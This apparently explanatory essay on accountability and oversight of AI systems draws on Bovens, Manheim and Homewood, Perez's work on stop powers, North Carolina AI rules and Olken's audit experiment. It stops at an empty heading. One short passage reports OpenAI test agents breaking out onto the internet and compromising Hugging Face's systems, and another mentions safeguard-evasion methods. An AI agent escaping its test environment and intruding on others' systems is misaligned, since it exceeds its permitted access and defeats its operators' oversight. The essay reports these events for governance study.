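# What gives oversight bodies and complaint channels real authority over AI systems and the organisations that run them

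## Who answers to whom when an AI system does harm

Public agencies and companies use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview. When such a decision is wrong, the organisation's own complaints desk, a regulator, an ombudsman or a court may get involved. Some of these bodies can order the organisation to change the decision or switch the system off, some can only recommend it, and some can only examine what happened. Scholars of public administration have long studied such arrangements as "accountability", and much of the recent writing on AI borrows their vocabulary.

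In an invented case, a woman receives housing benefit from her city. The city's benefits office has bought a scoring system from a software company, which built it from records of past fraud investigations. Every month the system scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the estimated risk that it is wrong, and any claim above 80 appears on a caseworker's screen with a proposed reduction. The woman works irregular shifts, so her income varies, and her claim scores 86. The caseworker has forty such claims to get through that day and accepts the proposal. The office writes to tell the woman that her benefit will fall by a third from the next month, but the letter does not include the score.

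The software company is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system. The benefits office is the *operator*, which uses the system and decides how to act on its outputs (EU law calls this the "deployer"). One organisation can be both, as when a bank builds its own credit model. The caseworker is the *human supervisor*, the person whose job is to watch this system and override it when it errs. The woman is the *affected person*. She has never used the system, has no contract with the developer, and may not know the system exists.

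### Bovens's definition of accountability

Much of the literature on AI accountability starts from a definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Under this definition, an actor is accountable to a *forum* if it is obliged to explain what it did and give its reasons, if the forum can question it and judge its conduct, and if consequences may follow for the actor. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but the actor must feel bound by it.

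This kind of account-giving usually has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum. The benefits office would hand over its threshold, its figures on how many reductions later proved mistaken, and its reasons for this reduction. The forum then questions the actor. It might ask why an irregular income counts as a sign of fraud, and whether anyone checked the old investigation records for bias before the company built a system from them. Finally, the forum judges, and may find that the office had no good reason for the cut.

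Suppose the office had instead published the system's code and error rates on its website. Bovens treats such openness as a prerequisite of accountability, because forums need information, but not as a substitute for it. Publishing the material does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it or anyone to answer follow-up questions. Consultation is not a substitute either. An office that invites claimants to a workshop before it buys a system is collecting views on a future decision, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense means having to justify past conduct.

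The seventh element, the possibility of sanctions, has caused the most argument. Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that this possibility, whether or not anyone ever imposes sanctions, separates answering for one's conduct from the "non-committal provision of information". In the benefit case, the office can send the claimant any answer it likes if a bad answer can have no consequences. The possibility of sanctions also affects conduct in advance, since organisations that expect a hostile judgement often adjust what they do.

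Bovens uses the word "consequences" in his definition rather than "sanction". "Sanction" sounds formal and legal, and would exclude ombudsmen, the independent officials who investigate grievances against public bodies. In many countries they have no formal power to punish, but Bovens observes that they can be very effective in securing redress. "Sanction" would also suggest that forums exist only to find fault, when they often approve of what they see. His consequences include fines, civil remedies, a ruined reputation, and a forum's power to block or amend a decision. The forum need not bring them about itself. For example, an ombudsman may publish a critical report that leads parliament to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency.

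This category is broad enough to include both an awkward television interview and a binding order to restore the woman's benefit. The breadth does no harm for Bovens's purpose, which was to establish whether a body is subject to accountability at all. But the category does not identify which forums have authority over an operator, meaning that they can stop or change what it does without its agreement.

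Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, a review of how political scientists use the term, required less than Bovens. He held that a forum must be able to punish an actor that refuses to inform it or to justify a decision. It need not be able to punish the decision itself, though that power gives it extra leverage. Lindberg's example is again the ombudsman, who typically cannot penalise an agency for a bad decision but can go to court if the agency withholds its reasons. He rejected definitions that drop sanctions altogether, because decision-makers would then account for themselves only as far as they liked. For AI, Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, is stricter. He argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, and that the process should end in an update to the system, since the point is to protect people from the next bad decision.

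Both positions are coherent. But on Lindberg's minimum, a benefits office could meet its obligations by fully explaining the cut, even if it left the cut in place and the claimant still received a third less. Anyone assessing what a complaint achieves also has to consider what follows an adverse judgement, which Bovens's wording at least includes.

Lindberg adds that the forum needs a standard to judge by. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), also lists standards among its five elements of accountability, along with the actor, the forum, the process and the implications. If no rule settles how many wrongful reductions are too many, or whether irregular income may count against a claimant, a forum can question the benefits office but has little basis for a verdict.

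People who call a company or an algorithm "accountable" usually mean it as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) separated this sense, accountability as a virtue of organisations that behave openly and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism, the relation between an actor and a forum that can question it. He cited a count of bills in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found that 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term had the word in their titles and that most of them hardly used it again. A developer can have the virtue, or claim it, even when no forum has the power to question it.

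### Who is the actor, and who is the forum?

The actor who answers for an AI system's harm has to be the developer, the operator, or somebody who works for one of them. Kun often writes as though the AI system were the one to answer, and complains that people cannot question or sanction it. But when he describes how accountability would work, the forum questions "a responsible party". That version is sounder, because a chatbot on the benefits office's website could produce a fluent justification of the cut, but it has no obligation to the claimant and nothing to lose if the justification is false. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the rationales that AI models produce, says one barrier to accountability is that AI systems' increasingly human manner encourages users to treat them as accountable persons, though they lack the moral standing of persons.

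Choosing among the developer, the office and the caseworker is harder, because each contributed only part of the decision. The developer supplied a score, the office set a threshold and left the decision to a caseworker, and the caseworker accepted what was on the screen. This is the "problem of many hands", and Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Courts and administrative bodies often treat the organisation as a whole, so they don't have to establish which official did what. Judging individuals is fairer in principle, but it can go wrong, particularly for people who supervise AI systems. Lindberg points out that only someone with discretion can properly be held accountable. A person who merely carries out another's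 will is a puppet and sometimes ends up as a scapegoat. A caseworker with forty claims a day and no practical way to reject a score is close to that position.

The claimant herself might be the forum, since she has one of the two grounds for demanding an account that Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, take from the political scientist Richard Mulgan. Her ground is that the actor has harmed her rights or interests. The other is ownership, which lets voters ask what became of the power they delegated to their representatives. Lindberg cautions, however, that people affected by a decision do not necessarily have the right to hold the decision-maker to account.

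*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless treats people in her position as forums. It analyses 43 cases of *contestation*, in which people made explicit demands of those responsible for an AI system. Quietly evading or gaming a system does not count, because it calls nobody to account. Individuals who had suffered harm mostly complained or sued. Public-interest groups also went to regulators, brought class actions and ran campaigns, while unions and employees sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. Some won outright, such as the British students whose protests forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-levels, the school-leaving exams. But Pi and colleagues also found organisations that denied responsibility, restricted the means of objecting or stalled. By Bovens's test, a person whom the operator can safely ignore is claiming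 to be a forum but is not yet one. She needs a way to take her objection to a body that is.

### The channels

The National Audit Office's *Citizen Redress* (2005), a first attempt by the British state auditor to map routes to redress across central government, begins by distinguishing complaints from appeals, a distinction that officials take for granted and the public mostly does not understand. A complaint concerns how an organisation handled a case, while an appeal concerns whether its decision was correct. A claimant whose benefit has been cut is complaining if she writes that nobody answers the telephone and that the letter gave no reasons, but appealing if she writes that her income was within the limit and the cut is a mistake. An appeal can succeed even if nobody was at fault, for instance because she left a payslip out of her original form.

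| Channel | Who starts it | Who decides | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | The affected person | Staff of the organisation concerned | How it treated her |
| Appeal | The affected person | A reviewer in the organisation, or an independent tribunal | Whether the decision was correct |
| Regulator's complaint procedure | The affected person, or a group where the rules allow it | The regulator | Whether the organisation broke rules that the regulator enforces |
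| Ombudsman | The affected person, usually after an internal complaint | The ombudsman, often by recommendation only | Maladministration or poor service |
| Lawsuit | Anyone with a legal right to sue | A court | Whether the decision was lawful, or whether the claimant is due compensation |
| Audit | The auditor, a public authority or the organisation itself | The auditor on the findings, usually others on what follows | Whether the system or organisation meets a standard |
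| Incident report | Usually the developer or operator, in some schemes anyone | The body that receives it, if it has powers to act | What went wrong, and whether to investigate |
| Whistleblowing report | An employee or other insider | The manager or authority that receives it | Whether wrongdoing took place |

The National Audit Office describes the routes open to an individual as a ladder. The lower rungs are local and informal, and each higher one is more formal, costs more and handles fewer cases. It roughly estimated that in 2003–04 a new complaint cost £155, an appeal cost £455, and a case before an ombudsman or other independent complaints handler mostly cost between £1,500 and £2,000.

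Ombudsmen and regulators are both outside bodies that accept complaints, but they use them differently. An ombudsman takes up the individual's grievance, has extensive rights to see papers, and can recommend compensation. A regulator enforces rules across a whole sector and may treat a complaint mainly as information. The National Audit Office's *Public service markets* (2015) gives Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care, as examples of regulators that can use complaints data to inform their inspections. A claimant's letter might therefore help to bring about an inspection of the benefits office without resolving her own case.

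Lawsuits against public bodies take two main forms. In judicial review, a judge checks whether an administrative action was lawful and reasonable, and may order the agency to halt it. The National Audit Office notes that ordinary citizens rarely use this procedure because it is expensive. The other form is a claim for damages for harm that resulted from an agency's failure to take proper care.

Audits, incident reports and whistleblowing can start without a complaint from an affected person, and they usually concern the system as a whole. Kun traces one type of AI audit to older studies of discrimination, in which researchers sent two people who differed in one respect, such as ethnicity, to the same landlord and compared how he treated them. An auditor could likewise give the scoring system pairs of test claims that differ only in how regular the income is. The findings might be damning,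 but Bovens observes that audit offices usually cannot enforce the improvements they suggest.

An incident report describes a harm or a near miss, and normally comes from the organisation that built or ran the system. A regulator that receives one may be able to open an investigation, but nobody has to decide anything in response to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection from which Pi and colleagues drew some of their cases. A whistleblowing report also comes from inside the organisation, but from an individual, often against the employer's wishes. The caseworker would be whistleblowing if they noticed that shift workers kept turning up on the screen and told a regulator after a manager had dismissed the concern. The caseworker need not have been harmed, and the claimant might never hear of the report.

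Whether any of this helps the claimant depends on four conditions. She needs *standing*, which means the body she writes to must accept a complaint from her. She needs *uptake*, which means the body must examine her complaint as a claim and answer it, rather than file it as feedback. She needs a *remedy*, so that a successful complaint restores her benefit, changes the scoring system, or both. The *timing* also has to be right, because a favourable ruling will not get her flat back if she has already lost it over unpaid rent.

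## The difference between watching a system and being able to stop it

Suppose the claimant's city has an AI officer, who receives monthly figures on the scoring system, and an ethics panel, which advises the benefits office on how to use it. A tribunal also hears appeals against benefit decisions. Officials could truthfully tell her that all three oversee the system, but only the tribunal can restore her money if the office insists on the cut. Authors disagree about whether "oversight", a common word in AI law and policy, includes the power to act.

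### Monitoring, oversight and control

In *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight*, a study of company boards, Cullen and Brennan (2017) tried to separate the three terms. They collected earlier definitions and found that some writers used the terms interchangeably. They also held 25 interviews and a focus group with directors of investment funds in Ireland. Such a fund is usually a company with its own board but no employees. The promoter, the financial firm that creates the fund, designs it, selects its directors and in practice chooses who manages the money. None of the directors used the word "control" for what they did, and one said, "It's oversight; it cannot be control."

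Cullen and Brennan distinguish control, monitoring and oversight by whether a body observes managers directly or from a distance, and whether it can act on what it sees. Control combines direct observation with direct action, such as dismissing a manager or vetoing a plan. Monitoring is direct observation without action. Oversight is observation from a distance by people who can act only through somebody else, which makes it the weakest of the three. Shareholders also observe from a distance, but they can act directly by withdrawing their money. Cullen and Brennan concede that these are ideal types and that real boards don't fit them neatly.

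AI researchers often use "oversight" in a much stronger sense. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it. A radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-written report is overseeing the system, and so is a compliance officer who can order the hospital to retrain it. A fund director who can only watch and report would not qualify. The meaning of "control" varies too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the word in the engineering sense of a feedback loop, which includes both monitoring a system and switching it off.

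Cullen and Brennan describe an "expectations gap" in the fund industry, where regulators speak of oversight but expect boards to negotiate fees and approve managers' contracts as if the boards were in charge. Investors may then neglect their own checks because they assume the board is in control. A law that requires "human oversight" of an AI system could mislead affected people in the same way. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

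In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define control as the operational work that engineers and managers do before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or takes place at the level of policy and governance. They call the two together "supervision". They classify oversight by whether people watch continuously ("active") or become involved only when something prompts them ("passive"), and by whether the aim is to prevent a failure, repair it or learn from it. The table applies their main categories to the benefits office and adds the question of who could force a change.

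| Category | Manheim and Homewood's example | In the benefits office | Who could force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Limits written into the software | The system cannot propose a cut above 10 per cent | Whoever sets the limit |
| Active preventive oversight | Red-teaming, in which testers look for faults before launch | Testers enter invented claims with irregular incomes | Nobody, unless the testers can block the launch |
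| Passive preventive oversight | Anomaly detection that alerts a person | An alarm sounds when cuts double within a week | The person alerted, if they can pause the system |
| Remedial oversight | Appeal to a human reviewer | The tribunal restores a claimant's benefit | The tribunal |
| Non-reactive oversight | Reports of accidents and near misses | The office keeps a log of mistaken cuts | Nobody |

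Manheim and Homewood also claim that preventive oversight ultimately requires control. If testers discover before launch that the system penalises shift workers, nobody is protected until someone retrains the model, caps the cuts or cancels the launch, and each of those steps is a control. The claim nearly follows from the definitions, but it is useful for checking what operators promise. An office that says its monitoring prevents wrongful cuts should be able to name the control that an alarm triggers and the person who operates it. Manheim and Homewood accept that review after the event can make managers more careful beforehand, though this depends on how the managers respond.

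Their boundary between control and oversight can depend on how a system is described. In their example, an inspector on a factory line rejects faulty products. They accept that management can choose whether to describe this as an automated line with separate human oversight or as a single system with human control built in. The inspector can reject a product under either description, so the label does not determine who can stop what.

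The most important question about authority is whether a decision binds anyone. *Monitoring* here means collecting information about a system or its operator without the power to change what either does, which includes what Cullen and Brennan call oversight. *Oversight with authority* means supervision whose decisions can stop or change a system, or bind its operator, without the operator's agreement at the time. A tribunal that restores a benefit six months later has authority in this sense, while an office that logs a system's near misses is only monitoring, although Manheim and Homewood would call both oversight.

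### A test for authority

The definition can serve as a three-part test. The body's decision must change what the system does or what the operator may do, it must take effect whether or not the operator consents at the time, and somebody must have a duty to carry it out.

If an auditor reports that the scoring system flags shift workers twice as often as other claimants, the benefits office can keep using it until somebody else decides otherwise. This is why real authority requires that an oversight body's own decision have an effect. That effect can be on what the operator is allowed to do, since courts and regulators seldom change the software themselves. For example, a judge who forbids the office to cut benefits because of a score changes what the office may legally do before anyone changes the code.

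Consent matters because, if the office may decline a panel's advice, the panel can give the claimant only what the office is willing to give. The words "at that moment" allow for consent given in advance. For example, an office may sign a contract that makes an arbitrator's rulings binding, after which it cannot refuse a ruling because it dislikes the result. If it could cancel the contract on the day it lost and ignore the ruling, the arbitrator would have no authority over it.

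Two events in June 2026 show the difference. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department directed the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied. The same month, OpenAI, another developer, delayed a model's release at the government's request. It did so under protest, and the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements. Officials had given Anthropic an order, but they relied on influence to get the delay from OpenAI.

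The same distinction applies inside an organisation. A caseworker who rejects a score is part of the operator, so in one sense the operator is overruling itself. The caseworker has real authority if the rejection stands even when their manager would have preferred the cut. If the manager must approve each rejection, the manager holds that authority.

The duty to carry out a decision is easy to overlook. Suppose the tribunal rules that the system may not treat irregular income as a sign of fraud, but the ruling binds only the benefits office, and the developer runs the model on its own servers. The office's staff cannot alter the score. Nobody has to put the ruling into effect unless the office must stop using the score or has a contract that obliges the developer to change the model.

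Perez thinks this problem is harder with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as web browsers and program code. Different organisations may run the model, the tools and the cloud servers, so stopping the activity at one point can leave it running at another. He surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully settled how the parties should coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Perez argues that such provisions rarely specify who may use the button and when, and who answers for the harm if nobody acts in time.

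### Power over the machine and power over the organisation

A caseworker who rejects a score and a technician who shuts down the server have power over the system. They can interrupt it at once, but the organisation can run it again the next day unless somebody prevents that. A regulator usually has power over the organisation. It can order the organisation to stop using the system, or withdraw its licence if it needs one. The regulator can often impose a fine too, but an organisation that pays can carry on as before unless an order comes with the fine. Power over the organisation can produce a more lasting change than an interruption, but it depends on what the organisation is able to do.

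The directive to Anthropic had a wider effect than its wording required because the company had no means of sorting users by nationality. Officials told it to keep foreign nationals, including those it employed, away from the models, and the company itself withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method of evading the models' safeguards that had prompted the directive.

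A month later, during a test, agents that OpenAI was running broke out onto the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but it could not give orders to an operator it had not identified.

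Perez has some evidence on which kind of power tends to be missing. He had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, no person or mechanism stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop had been possible, the obstacle depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority to use them. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. These results depend on language models' judgements about what could have happened, and on which incidents people report. But the pattern fits the benefits case, where any competent technician could turn the scoring system off but it is hard to find someone who can require it.

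### Hard cases

Suppose a benefits office has followed an ombudsman's recommendations in 98 of the last 100 cases. Cullen and Brennan quote the economist Edward Herman, who defines control to include influence over the people who decide. The ombudsman has control by that definition but not by the test above, because each recommendation takes effect only if the office consents. The 98 claimants got what a binding order would have given them, but only because the office was willing to accept those recommendations, and an ombudsman who wants to preserve that record has a reason to ask for little. If the ombudsman recommended something expensive, such as scrapping the scoring system, the office could refuse. The test has to be applied to each power separately, because the same official can still have authority on a narrower point. Lindberg's ombudsman, who can go to court when an agency withholds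 its reasons, can compel an explanation but not a different decision.

An ethics board that is called advisory can still pass the test. It has authority if the developer's charter forbids releasing a model without the board's approval, and if management cannot overrule the board or replace its members when they refuse. By contrast, the fund boards that Cullen and Brennan describe have the legal power to appoint the fund's managers, but in practice the promoter has already chosen them. One director said that decisions to merge or close a fund came into the boardroom "for ratification". Anyone applying the test to a board therefore needs to know who appoints its members and who can remove them.

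With an automatic shut-off, there may be no body making a decision. For example, software could halt the scoring system whenever the tribunal overturns more than 5 per cent of a month's cuts. Manheim and Homewood would class this as technical control, and it could work very well. But a claimant could not put her case to it, and a single disastrous error would not trigger it. Any authority belongs to the people who set the threshold and those who can restart the system. If the benefits office can raise the threshold or restart the system that afternoon, the shut-off is the office's own safety device. A regulator that sets the threshold and must approve any restart does have authority, and has exercised it in advance by setting the threshold. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the conditions for restarting.

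A regulator that has had the power to suspend AI systems for ten years and has never used it still passes the test, because the test concerns what its decision would do. Operators may have behaved well because they feared suspension, but the regulator may also lack the staff, the evidence or the will to act. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator. Any passenger was entitled to press the stop button, but for more than twenty minutes people went by without pressing it, and the man died ten days later. To find out why a regulator has never suspended a system, one would look at the occasions that called for a suspension. If the regulator investigated or threatened an order and the operator then changed course, the power had some effect. If the regulator did nothing, affected people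 have little reason to rely on it.

### What an affected person can invoke

An oversight body can have full authority over the benefits office and still be useless to the claimant if she has no way to get it to act. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for judging government rules on AI from the claimant's position. The title refers to the economist Amartya Sen's contrast between formal rules and institutions (*niti*) and what they deliver to people (*nyaya*).

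They distinguish "procedural visibility" from "public contestability". A rule creates visibility when it lets the state know which AI systems it runs, who is responsible for them and how officials reviewed them. It creates contestability when an affected person can use it to find out that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and have it corrected. A public list of the city's AI systems provides visibility, but it gives the claimant no way to get her money back.

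A rule can impose a duty on an agency without giving the people affected a right to invoke it. Suppose a rule requires the benefits office to tell claimants when it uses the scoring system, and the office fails to do so. The office's superiors may reprimand it, but a claimant can invoke the rule herself only if it also gives her a right. Colorado's 2026 law falls in between. It provides for notice, correction and human review, but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and gives individuals no right to sue.

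Gaikwad and colleagues turn these distinctions into four questions for any law, order or plan:

1. Who is affected?
2. What harm is tracked?
3. Where can a person complain?
4. Who has authority to correct it?

The questions about people and harms cover what the state records. A government can answer them in detail and still leave blank the questions about complaint and correction, which cover what an affected person can do.

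The researchers tried the framework on North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the publication of its AI "roadmap" in July 2026. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. A language model proposed classifications for the texts, and the researchers checked these and judged for themselves which provisions had legal force. The table gives their answers on complaint and correction for six North Carolina instruments, as of 8 September 2026.

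| Instrument | Status | Where a person can complain | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Use Framework for state agencies | In effect as internal direction | No route | The agency, but a person cannot enforce this |
| Executive Order No. 24, on AI in state government | In effect | No procedure for individuals | Agency oversight teams, with no binding correction for individuals |
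| AI roadmap | Advisory | A planned feedback channel, read by staff | Nobody with binding power, though a human makes final benefits decisions |
| Senate Bill 735, on AI safety incidents | Proposed | No procedure for individuals | The attorney general |
| House Bill 934, on deepfakes | Proposed | A civil lawsuit | The courts |
| Session Law 2024-37, on AI-generated sexual images of minors and altered private images | In effect | A criminal report or civil lawsuit | Courts and prosecutors |

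Gaikwad and colleagues call the way the state governs its own AI systems "visibility-first governance". Agencies must already keep inventories, document their compliance and notify people whom a system may affect, but the document that contains the notification duty, by its own terms, creates no enforceable right. Challenge and correction are only recommended. The only AI-specific remedy in force applies to individuals who make or share abusive images, not to agencies that make mistakes.

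A North Carolinian who loses a benefit can inspect her case file and appeal to a county hearing, then to a state hearing and then to a court. Gaikwad and colleagues found that the AI instruments give her nothing to invoke beyond these general rights. This matters because a claimant who does not know that a system scored her has little reason to question the score.

Gaikwad and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to a division of powers. The governor could order inventories without the legislature, but enforceable rights require legislation, and both bills in the table remain in committee. "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates," one council member said. Limited capacity also played a part, since an office can add an inventory to its existing reporting but needs new staff and legal powers to run a complaints process. The researchers suggest that inventories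 and a published plan could win public trust before any binding protection exists, and that legislators might then treat the matter as settled. They present this as a hypothesis to test against the roadmap's deadlines, such as the feedback channel due in December 2026 and the disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions due in March 2027.

The study covers one state in depth and has only one report from each of the other 18, which is too little to compare or rank them. Different people were interviewed before and after the roadmap. All of them sat on the council, so the study includes no accounts from residents who have been subject to a system's decisions. Gaikwad and colleagues also did not measure how claimants fared. Claimants may be well protected without any right of their own where superiors strictly enforce an agency's duties, and the North Carolina documents cannot show how often that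 happens.

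## Whether information alone changes conduct

An operator can change its conduct without being ordered to. Suppose a local newspaper reports that the city's scoring system flags shift workers twice as often as other claimants. Councillors facing a spring election read the story, and the benefits office drops the system within a month. Neither the newspaper nor its readers could have forced the office to stop using it, so they fail the test for authority. Yet they did more for claimants than a tribunal that hears one appeal at a time. If exposure regularly has this effect, the difference between monitoring and authority matters less than the definitions suggest.

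The argument rests on three premises:

1. Information about the operator's conduct reaches people who care about it.
2. Those people can act on it together.
3. Their action costs the operator more than it gains by carrying on.

Published information may not reach the people it concerns. In December 2020 the US government told federal agencies to list the AI systems they use. As Gaikwad and colleagues recount, a 2024 memorandum added a duty to notify people, and its replacement in April 2025 dropped that duty but kept the lists. A claimant who has never heard of a system has no reason to search such a list, though a journalist might.

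Even people who know about a problem may find it hard to act together. Every claimant would gain from a campaign against the scoring system, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. Some people are also afraid. Fox (2014), a political scientist reviewing evidence on citizen monitoring for a World Bank programme, cites news reports of at least 41 killings of people who had filed requests under India's right-to-information law. The claimant doesn't face that risk, but she may still hesitate to criticise the office that pays her rent.

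How much bad publicity hurts an operator depends on what it has to lose. A company with competitors can lose customers. Claimants have nowhere else to claim, so bad publicity hurts a benefits office only through people it depends on, such as the councillors who set its budget.

### The deterrence condition

Economists express the premise about cost as a simple inequality. An organisation that weighs only gains and losses will refrain from misconduct if

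p × S > G

where p is the chance that somebody detects the misconduct, S is what detection then costs the organisation, and G is what the organisation gains from the misconduct. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces the underlying idea at least to Gary Becker and George Stigler, who proposed in 1974 that the right combination of monitoring and punishment could control corruption.

Suppose the developer of the scoring system saves £100,000 a year by not testing how the system treats irregular incomes. Inspectors are 99 per cent certain to notice, but nothing happens to the developer when they do. Its expected loss is zero, and would still be zero if the inspectors were infallible. If they had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing, but detection cost the developer £1.5 million, the expected loss would be £150,000 and testing would be cheaper.

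Customers, as well as officials, can impose the sanction. If the inspectors' report would lose the developer £200,000 in contracts, a 99% chance of detection makes the expected loss £198,000, which is enough to deter it. But this assumes that customers read the report and act on it. If the report has only a 50% chance of reaching them, and they then have a 20% chance of cancelling, the expected loss falls to 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.2 × £200,000, or £19,800, and the developer carries on as before. Because the three probabilities are multiplied, a very low value for any one of them keeps the expected loss small, even if the other two are high.

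The inequality treats the organisation as a single person. But an agency may pay a fine from its budget without affecting the manager who chose the system, while a bad headline may lose that manager a promotion. Concern for reputation can therefore deter some people whom a fine would not.

More detection also does little good if most of the violators it catches face little or no penalty. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes a trial, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that covered 960 industrial plants. Inspectors visited a randomly chosen half of the plants about twice as often as the rest, but those plants improved their compliance with pollution limits only slightly. The regulator had the power to close plants, but it kept its severe penalties for extreme polluters, and its own targeted inspections were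 already good at finding them. The extra, randomly assigned visits found fewer such cases. In effect, the trial doubled p mainly for plants whose S was close to zero, even though the regulator had formal authority over all of them.

### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

Olken tested whether government auditors or ordinary citizens prevent more theft from public works. In 2003, each of 608 villages on Java was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for sand that never arrived, or for work that villagers had done without pay.

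Olken raised the chance of a government audit from about 4 per cent to 100 per cent in a random selection of villages. These villages learned before construction began that they would be audited and that the auditors would read out the results at an open village meeting. In a separate random selection of villages, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which the builders had to account for the money. Some invitations came with an anonymous comment form. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them, priced the materials with local suppliers and asked workers about their wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

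| Kind of monitoring | Missing from main road items | Missing from materials | Missing from unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 27.7% without, 19.2% with | 24.0% without, 16.2% with | 31.2% without, 23.1% with |
| Invitations | 25.2% without, 23.0% with | 20.9% without, 22.1% with | 36.9% without, 18.0% with |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% without, 22.8% with | 20.9% without, 18.0% with | 36.9% without, 26.7% with |

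Of these differences, only the overall fall with audits and the fall in missing wages with invitations are statistically significant even at a lenient threshold. In one of Olken's three specifications, the overall effect of the audits shrinks to about 5 points and is no longer significant. But when he included culverts and other works beside the road, the audits cut missing spending by about 9 points in all three specifications.

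Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or roughly 30 per cent of the level in unaudited villages. Fox describes this as a fall of 8 points from 24 per cent, but 24 per cent is the average for all the villages, including the audited ones. The baseline should be 27.7 per cent. The error makes little difference to Fox's argument, which is about why the audits worked.

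The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did. Olken's engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already had one audit did no better than those still waiting for theirs. The auditors found faults in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not prove theft in court. Prosecutions of village officials were rare in any case.

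Fox argues that the officials were mainly afraid of their neighbours. He attributes the audits' effect to the promise to read the findings aloud, which he says development experts overlook when they cite the study as proof that central audits work. Olken's results offer some support. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6 per cent. Fox's explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Every audited village expected both an audit and a public reading, so the results cannot show what the audits would have achieved if the findings had gone only to the government. Officials also had another reason to fear the audits, because they risked losing future project money for the village.

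If he is right, the Indonesian audits are good evidence that exposure can discipline people, since the auditors only reported what they found and left any punishment to others. But the effect may have been temporary. Scott Guggenheim, who had worked on the programme for the World Bank, told Fox that local officials later learned that sanctions rarely followed an audit. He also said the auditors were unusually diligent during the experiment because they were paid on time and somebody checked their work. The government later audited more than 80 per cent of local projects in 70,000 villages, but its monitoring data do not show whether the public readings spread as well.

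Community monitoring had little overall effect, even though villagers had the formal power to hold back funds. The builders received their money in three instalments, and a village meeting had to approve the accounts before each of the last two. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, but meetings took serious action, such as demanding money back or asking for an outside audit, only about 3 per cent of the time.

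Villagers were better at protecting wages, and the invitations roughly halved the wage money that went missing. Olken suggests that a worker who has lost pay has a personal reason to speak up, while stolen gravel is a small loss to each villager. Ignorance of the theft of materials does not seem to explain the difference, because villagers' suspicions matched overcharging for materials more closely than they matched missing wages. The effect on wages was also smaller where more workers lived elsewhere and could not attend, though Olken calls this evidence speculative. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out, because village officials could otherwise steer the forms to their own supporters.

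The audits may also have shifted some misconduct into areas the auditors did not check. Auditors examined accounts and construction but not family ties, and in audited villages relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Fox describes a similar shift in India, where public audits of a rural employment programme reduced wage theft but officials turned to inflating the bills for materials.

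*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which shares its main title with Olken's earlier paper, builds on his experiment and separates villages with audits from those without. Community monitoring substantially reduced missing spending in villages without audits, but this effect disappeared in villages with them. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista argue that people who expect competent auditors leave the monitoring to them. Fox, by contrast, concludes from the same experiment that audits and citizens reinforced each other. Both claims can be true if villagers served as an audience for the auditors' findings but did less checking of their own.

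### Schools and clinics

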